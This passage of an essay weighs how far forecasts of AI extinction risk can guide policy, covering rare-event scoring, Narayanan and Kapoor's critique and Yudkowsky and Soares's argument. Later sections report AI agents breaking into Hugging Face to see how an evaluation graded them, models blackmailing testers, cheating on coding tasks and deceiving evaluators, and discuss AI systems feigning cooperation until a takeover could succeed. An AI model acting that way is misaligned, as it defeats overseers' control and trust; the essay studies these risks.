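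Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, where Philip Tetlock's research team beat its competitors by wide margins on more than 400 questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose events to which experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance and avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day.

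That makes sense for comparing forecasters, but it leaves out the range that matters most for extinction. Tetlock and colleagues accept good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody had tested how quickly this happens, so critics couldn't know that the methods were useless for rare events.

The main critic was Taleb, who had earlier tried to work out a common position with Tetlock. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish yes-or-no predictions from situations where the size of the outcome matters. A forecaster who is asked whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people gets the same score whether it kills two million or two hundred million, but a government has to prepare for very different losses. A forecaster can therefore have an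 excellent record on yes-or-no questions and still badly misjudge the worst outcomes.

The 2022 tournament partly met this objection by asking about two sizes of disaster, but the gap between them was very large. One commenter on Morris's post wanted questions about intermediate losses, because forecasters thinking about extinction may actually have imagined the death of 99 percent of humanity, which would leave 80 million people alive.

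A recent example of the problem comes from Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), who in *Is Capability a Liability?* asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, including simulated epidemics, measles cases and hyperinflation. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes because they set the upper end too high. The same forecasts made these models look better when the researchers scored only whether a quantity would pass a conventional threshold, but worse when the scoring included the extremes.

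Taleb and Tetlock's collaboration broke down. Tetlock and colleagues say this was partly because Taleb's side thought it could take centuries to discover who was well calibrated about extreme events, and that trying to improve such forecasts distracted people from preparing for disasters. Tetlock's side replied that preparing for disasters is expensive, so people have to choose which ones to prepare for, and that this choice involves probabilities even if nobody states them. Both points can be true, because a government may have to rely on rough probabilities of rare disasters without being able to find out whose are best.

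### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor try to show how hard it is to find out whether very small probabilities are accurate. They use two common ways of scoring forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, very close to the perfect score of 0, despite overestimating the probability by a factor of 10,000.

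In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports a probability below ε, which is set at 0.01. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Ignoring constant factors, F's average advantage per question is ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck adds noise to each forecaster's average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*) after *N* questions. For the advantage to stand out from the noise, *N* has to be around 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score, and around 1/ε<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record that they exaggerate small probabilities in this way.

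These totals assume that F and G answer different questions, so that one of them may simply get luckier events. In a tournament, people can answer the same ones. F and G then get identical scores on the 99 percent of questions where they agree, and the luck on those questions cancels out. By the logarithmic score, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead, the average advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference, which gives

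*N* = 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 10.8 ÷ ε² ≈ 108,000

With the Brier score, the number is about 81,000 questions. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either scoring rule, instead of a hundred million or a trillion. Only about 1,000 of them would concern events with a chance below 1 percent, and the rest would contribute nothing to the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about rare events would need only about 1,000 questions.

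A larger exaggeration is easier to expose. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, and none of them happens. If 1 percent had been right, the chance of this would have been

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 4.9 percent

whereas with the true chances it is 99.97 percent. The 300 quiet results favour the lower figure by about 20 to 1. It would take about 790 such questions to count as heavily against an estimate of 0.38 percent, and about 30,000 against an estimate of 1 in 10,000. These are large numbers, but many things could happen to many people or places in a year, and researchers could collect questions about them.

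Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance at all gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But, as they accept in a note, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 in 100,000 should report about 5 percent. That is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one, but it is also the right estimate of the event's probability, for the same reason as in the Bates example. A high figure can therefore reflect doubt about which model is right, rather than an attempt to avoid a large penalty.

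Estimates of AI extinction risk are hard to check mainly because no set of 300 independent extinction questions exists. Only a few causes could plausibly kill everyone, and many conditions, such as a war between great powers, would affect several of them at once. Asking the same question every year wouldn't produce independent cases either, because a forecaster's mistake about how AI systems behave would affect every year's answer. And, as with the count of past inventions, any record will contain only years in which humanity survived.

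Researchers could test how well forecasters handle small probabilities by asking them about other rare events. Someone who gives 1 percent to everything unusual would soon stand out, which would be a good reason to distrust their 1 percent for AI. But a forecaster could pass that test and still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a person with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is almost no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at predicting ordinary events is equally weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction from AI, and conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on the extinction estimates.

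## Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using extinction probabilities in policy

The difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In most of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they defend a claim about model uncertainty, that the probabilities of human extinction from AI that politicians hear lack a sound basis. They object to governments acting on these estimates, but not to researchers producing them or companies using them in their own planning. At the end, they also tell governments which policies to reject, but the unreliability of the estimates is not enough to support that advice.

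### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to past cases, work from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never one correct class, and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. With car accidents, choosing different data might change an estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could be compared with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of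 it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands technological progress or government well enough to do this for AI. Some researchers have used guesses about the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

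Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as a contrasting example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a decade and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact a million times as powerful would then happen about once every 156,000 years (10 × 5<sup>6</sup>). Scientists can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to calculate the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, the two calculations give a probability for an event nobody has seen.

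A long record of past events isn't enough for a reliable extinction estimate without the physics to support it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries a similar extrapolation with terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension covers another seven. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10<sup>1.5 × 7</sup>, or about 30 billion. Even for asteroids, according to titotal, nobody can reliably estimate whether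 humanity would manage to deflect one, so we have a good estimate only of the chance of impact, not of extinction.

Forecasts about AI therefore rest on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found speculation that anybody could have produced. The reasons included that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong. A forecaster who allows for that possibility, as Ord and colleagues recommend, therefore has to guess how likely it is.

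This is mostly right, though some evidence can inform the guess, as retraction rates did for the collider. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* is less dismissive of expert judgement. It finds that no single method is best and recommends using structured ways of consulting experts more often. It also finds that people who study existential risk often cite figures from poorly done work when sounder estimates exist.

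### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people owes them an explanation. They rely on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download. The people and companies who would lose by it are entitled to ask why, and if the government answers only that several forecasters put the risk of extinction at 5 percent, they have no reasoning to examine.

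This explains why Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind a company using the same figure. The 5 percent is just as accurate when a minister uses it, but the minister has to justify a decision to people who never agreed to it.

The principle gives less guidance about people who want protection. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can also ask the government why it allowed this, and they may not be satisfied to hear that the estimates were unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the absence of restrictions as the default, which is a respectable political view but can't be established by any finding about forecasts.

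### From unreliable estimates to rejected policies

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but to reject policies that "might seem compelling if we view x-risk [existential risk] as urgent and serious", above all restrictions on AI development. This moves their argument from estimates to policy. Nobody can tell whether the risk is urgent without knowing whether it is 0.01 percent or 10 percent.

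Narayanan and Kapoor try to close the gap partly by placing the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions. Because these people rely on high estimates, they must justify those estimates and answer any suspicion that the numbers are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because nobody is demanding restrictions on the grounds that the risk is small.

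This argument works better than Cowen's step from ignorance to "pretty unlikely", because a burden of proof isn't a forecast. A court that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't found that the defendant is innocent. A government could likewise decline to restrict AI while admitting that the risk might be 10 percent, but it couldn't then tell the public that the risk was low.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that biases inflate the estimates does concern the size of the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy to imagine AI changing it for the worse. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can also show commitment to the cause. The people who take up forecasting overlap with those who worry about existential risk. If forecasters shared a bias about elections, a few election results would reveal it, but there is no similar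 series of outcomes to reveal a shared bias about extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation doesn't show whether worried people are more likely to read about the subject, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or whether reading about it gives people good reasons to worry.

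titotal describes biases in both directions. One that raises estimates is a false kind of humility. An imaginary friend called Ed knows little about volcanoes and, not wanting to seem overconfident, gives a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed is too high by a factor of 700. Ed's ignorance of volcanoes was no reason to forget that such eruptions are very rare. In the other direction, people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that might leave them feeling doomed.

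Other items on titotal's list explain why the estimates vary, without favouring either side. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than several billion, so their error is limited. A small probability has no comparable lower limit, and in one survey AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Estimates can also cluster for bad reasons. If a respected thinker says 5 percent in an early report, others may stay close to that figure, and their agreement then looks like independent support.

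All this is good evidence that the estimates are unreliable. To show that they are too high, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the upward biases are stronger than the downward ones, and to dismiss the risk they would also have to say by how much. If the true probability were 0.5 percent, a tenth of a 5 percent estimate, the expected number of deaths would still be 40 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The first commenter under the essay asked how they could be confident of either claim if nobody can forecast that risk.

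The objection succeeds against the claim that restrictions are "unnecessary", which depends on how large the risk is. It is weaker against the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because people can sometimes know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Locking a fire exit, for example, makes a building more dangerous whatever the chance of a fire. But supporters of restrictions can reason in the same way and argue that slower development gives safety researchers more time. The dispute is then about how restrictions work, and the unreliability of extinction estimates favours neither side. Narayanan and Kapoor later made their own claim harder to defend by writing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

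Another commenter noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. Suppose everyone were certain that humanity would deflect any dangerous asteroid. The chance of extinction by asteroid would then be about zero, but someone would still need to build the deflector. With asteroids, one can estimate what the risk would be if people did nothing. The commenter saw no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them. A forecaster may likewise give a low figure for AI because they expect governments to pass strict laws, in which case the figure is no argument against passing them.

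### Are the numbers still useful?

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments would be worse off with words alone. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. The employee imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. AI then helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1 percent chance, and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80 percent chance, and raises their estimate only to 10.2 percent. Because both people gave numbers, others can see what each had expected.

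The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to extinction, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's original estimate for all causes involving AI. This supports the argument for using numbers, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had only said "negligible".

But numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 percent estimate of the chance of doom as techno-optimistic. They thought the figure was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic.

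The reply also gives an example of a useful forecast about a one-off event. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34 percent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. On 9 February, a news outlet was still announcing that Russia would not invade. The forecasters did well, but they could watch military movements and learned the answer within weeks. When an extinction estimate changes, it is harder to tell whether the forecasters have learned something or just responded to a change in how the question was asked, as members of the public did in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

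Alexander had defended probabilities for unique events earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin of unknown bias and something that may not be a coin at all, such as a roulette wheel or an election whose two outcomes someone has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". He gives heads a 50 percent probability in all three cases, and concludes that a probability is not meant to describe how much anyone knows, which people can ask about separately.

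He accepts that forecasters are less sure of their probabilities about AI than of those about elections. But he thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a tentative opinion. "Unlikely" could describe either a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of a Mars landing by 2050, and a space agency may want to act differently in each case.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Alexander's post and largely agree with it, since they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They disagree with a different part of his case. Alexander argues that when a leading forecasting team gives a political event a 17 percent chance, the number is valuable because an oil company that relied on the team's figures would do better than one that picked numbers at random. The team's record supports this. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction, so his argument shows that a probability of extinction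 is meaningful, but not that a government should trust any particular one.

### What a government needs besides the number

Two forecasts of 50 percent can rest on very different knowledge, so a government also needs to know what each forecast is based on. Alexander leaves it to the listener to ask. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* says the expert should explain it, because a decision-maker who doesn't know how sound an estimate is can easily act with too much confidence or too little.

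Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence in an estimate into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how little the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed before looking at the case. The second is the range of reasonable opinion. The third is responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study.

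They tested these distinctions on 223 national security officials. In one scenario, analysts gave a 60 or 75 percent chance that hostages were in a certain compound. The scenario also varied whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed slightly or significantly, and whether more investigation might change their view. Each kind of confidence had its own effect on how the officials judged the decision.

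Real decisions have depended on them as well. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more, and President Bush didn't attack. In 2011 estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. By then analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left at any time. President Obama ordered the raid, although his analysts were less certain than Bush's had been.

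In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that one can always condense a range like this into a single figure, provided that one reports confidence separately. An example shows why the separate report matters. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 percent, the disaster would cost 100 units, and a restriction costing 3 units would prevent it. The expected loss is 5, so the restriction is worth having. Now suppose a year's study would show that the chance is really either 0 or 50 percent, with a 10 percent chance that it is 50. The overall estimate is still 5 percent. But a government that waits, and restricts only after bad news, expects to pay

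0.1 × 3 = 0.3

Waiting saves 2.7 units on average, and is better if the chance of disaster during the year is below 2.7 percent. If no study could change the estimate, waiting would gain nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's three criteria for confidence in an estimate and say that estimates of AI extinction risk do poorly on two of them, the evidence and the range of opinion. They don't mention the third, how much new information could change an estimate, and it counts against their argument. In their 2024 essay they say that hardly any evidence could change people's minds about AI extinction. If so, governments gain nothing by waiting for better estimates and have to decide without them.

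By 2025 they were more hopeful about research. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily improbable. It was reasonable to act on the 2 percent estimate until better data came in, and the right way to act on it was to keep measuring.

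Estimates can agree closely without good evidence behind them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But developers train these models on much of the same human writing, so the models' agreement may only reflect what people have already written.

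### Resilience at both ends of the range

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that don't depend on knowing the risk. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They think AI will affect society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, though *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

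Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens with AI. These three protect democratic institutions such as the free press, build technical expertise in government, and set up direct defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. The fourth group includes promoting open models and competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course.

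If the risk is tiny, the first three groups are easy to defend because they have other benefits. They should also help if the risk is large, but they may not help enough. Suppose they would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever it is:

| Risk of extinction without them | Risk with them | Expected deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 720,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 72 million |
| 30% | 27% | 2.2 billion |

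These policies would be useful in every row, but they would clearly be insufficient in the last. Whether to add a restriction therefore still depends on roughly which row matches the actual level of risk.

The fourth group fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. They want policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and open models could do harm if superintelligence arrives. The decision would also be difficult to reverse, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

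Their better argument for the high end is that restrictions won't work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unknown dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other targets. This argument doesn't require the risk to be small, so people who fear AI much more can accept part of it. *AI is not normal technology*, for example, rejects their picture of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct.

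It works best against misuse by criminals and terrorists, whose targets can be defended in advance. It works less well against a system that escapes its developer's control, because the danger can begin before the model's release. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies are run as a key way to set the pace of development.

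They also call for urgent action on cyberattacks by AI agents, although they "cannot yet be certain" that attackers will gain the advantage. This is consistent with their principle about legitimacy, because citizens can examine the incidents for themselves. But it also shows that they require evidence of a specific danger, rather than a reliable probability, before a government acts.

Whether that is enough at the high end depends on whether small disasters come before large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think they do, and they see support for this in the recent incidents, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. But a few months of incidents can't show that every dangerous system will give such a warning, and many people who give high estimates fear a system that would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Narayanan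 (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that delay has its own risks. A government that plans to change course when such a break comes has to decide beforehand what signs would be enough, and so how probable the danger must look before it restricts anyone.

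## Yudkowsky and Soares: forecasting the outcome without forecasting the path

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can forecast extinction from AI well enough to guide a government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that much of AI's future is unforecastable, but they think the outcome can be forecast. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. They don't claim to know when or how everyone will die.

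### Hard calls and easy calls

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into hard calls and easy calls. The details of events are often hard calls, but their general direction can be an easy call for somebody who understands a few basic principles. *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, describes one of their examples, an ice cube in hot water. Anybody can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of every molecule.

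Their other main example is chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they imagine playing Stockfish 17, a very strong chess program. They couldn't predict its moves, because predicting them would require playing at least as well as Stockfish. But they could easily predict that it would win.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares address how someone could forecast the result of a chess game without forecasting the moves that determine it. They say that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them, and that a stronger player knows more of these consequences. When Stockfish makes a move that looks like a blunder, a sensible opponent concludes that they have missed something about the position.

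Yudkowsky had worked out the idea by 2008, in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player trying to guess the next move of former world champion Garry Kasparov can only pick the move that looks best, and would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes only the weak player's forecast of the result. In the other example, Yudkowsky is in a city he doesn't know, and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, wherever in the city they started.

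These examples refute a common argument for safety, in which critics ask exactly how an AI system would kill everyone and treat any gap in the answer as reassuring. A beginner playing Stockfish has no reason to expect to win just because they can't see how it could break through their defence.

The examples don't show that outcomes are usually predictable when paths are not. Nobody can predict the path of a roulette ball or where it will stop. Anyone who claims an outcome is easy to predict has to explain why it is more like the melting ice than the roulette ball.

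### What an easy call needs

Thermodynamics explains the ice cube case. Suppose a 20-gram cube at 0°C goes into 200 grams of water at 80°C, in a glass that loses no heat. Melting the ice takes 334 joules per gram, or about 6,700 joules. The water would release ten times as much by cooling to 0°C, so all the ice melts and the glass ends up at about 65°C. Anyone can check this with a thermometer. The same calculation shows that the forecast would fail for a block of ice heavier than about 200 grams, which would cool the water to 0°C before melting completely.

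Chess has exact rules that settle what counts as a win, and strong programs have a long record of beating people. The record matters because greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a win in every game. A careful child can hold any opponent to a draw at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky's confidence about reaching the airport also depended on knowing that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route and knew the city.

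No superintelligence has ever competed with humanity, so no such record supports the forecast about AI. That forecast needs separate reasons to think that the system would be far more capable than people, that its goals would conflict with human survival, and that nobody would correct it in time. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that the book's case depends on unsettled premises.

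### Much greater capability

The premise about capability has the best evidence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the institute's case, points out that AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain.

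But Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily practise it against itself. Outside such games, a system would have to learn partly from slow experiments, and some forecasts would remain impossible for it. Even a superintelligence couldn't predict a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces, according to the research group AI Impacts. This limit gives people only modest protection, because a system could keep correcting its plans as events unfolded.

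The book's argument also depends on the system defeating humanity as a whole, not just outthinking any individual, in a world where people initially control the power stations, factories and armies. AI Frontiers describes the advantages Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to have, such as making many copies of itself that work towards the same goal without rest. It could begin by hiring, persuading or blackmailing people. These are good reasons to expect a dangerous opponent, but the confidence that Stockfish will win comes from thousands of finished games, and there is no comparable record of AI systems fighting humanity.

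In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explains why anyone should expect superintelligence. Newport compares this to lecturing on fences for a cloned tyrannosaur without explaining how anyone could clone one. The objection matters to anyone deciding how urgently to act, but it doesn't challenge the conditional claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

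### Goals that nobody can predict

In the chess examples, the forecaster knows what the player wants. Yudkowsky wrote that he could predict the result of Kasparov's game "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". But he and Soares describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict", in a passage that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes.

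Someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20°C can forecast the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, but only because they know the setting. To predict extinction without knowing an AI system's goals, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that nearly all the goals a powerful system might have would lead it to kill everyone.

MIRI relies here on instrumental convergence. People might switch the system off, change its goal or use resources it needs, so it would have a reason to stop them even if it hated no one. Humans similarly destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Thorstad finds the defences of instrumental convergence too weak.

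Katja Grace, another AI researcher, makes a related objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. An agent that always does whatever best serves a single aim has a reason to control everything that could affect that aim, but companies may want, and training may produce, systems that pursue goals in a weaker sense. MIRI replies that long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them reliably must be persistent. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model found that a server it was meant to break into wasn't running, and started the server itself. But a system that persists at a task need not seek unlimited control, just as a plumber may try five ways to stop a leak and then go home.

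Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that developers won't manage to give AI systems safe goals. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, and humans evolved a taste for sweetness as a result. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Training might likewise produce an AI system whose real preferences match its developers' wishes only in the situations it met during training.

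Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, reply that natural selection and training are too different. Natural selection could act only on genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think a better comparison is a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. Such a child will very probably come to agree. Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer analogy, since breeders choose the traits they want and could select for friendliness.

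MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both tend to settle on the first simple solution that works well enough. Evolution therefore shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but not how often AI training will do this, because evolution is a single case of a rather different process.

### Whether people get only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before and after". Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They give the example of Microsoft, which is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems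 and fix them. They note that OpenAI made its models much more controllable in this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

The book's online supplement answers with a comparison to dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". The reasoning doesn't depend on dragons, though Barnett and colleagues dismiss it because dragons don't exist. A system that understands its situation and wants something its developers would forbid has a reason to cooperate for as long as a revolt would fail. Good behavior from a hundred versions would then be little evidence of how the first version that could succeed would behave.

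People would get warnings if some systems misjudged their chances or deceived their testers clumsily. MIRI reports that the first models to attempt such deception have been bad at it, and worries that this makes observers complacent. But developers also need clumsy attempts to find the problem. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of the book, expects near misses of this kind. He gives a 60 percent chance that, if other safeguards had failed, people would respond by shutting the dangerous systems down. That depends on companies and governments, and their response looks hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares take hope from how countries handled the Cold War and the ozone layer, so they don't think political failure is certain either.

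### The demand for a predictive record

Barnett and colleagues object more generally that the theory hasn't earned anyone's confidence. They want predictions about today's systems that could have turned out wrong, not a demonstration of an unfriendly superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training data never covered, and they rarely catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, but have maintained that each surprise was compatible with their view. According to Kris Yotam's wiki page *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic similarly found no evidence-based scientific case in the book.

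Part of the complaint concerns Yudkowsky's own record. In *On deference and Yudkowsky’s AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, says he read Yudkowsky's old papers and posts and found the record worse than he expected. He thought that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. This is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't show which of his premises is false.

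Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. In their supplement, they list six kinds of bad behaviour by models, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions, and claim that their theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all rare and recognisably human failings. A commenter on their essay thought the resemblance to human failings mattered little, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

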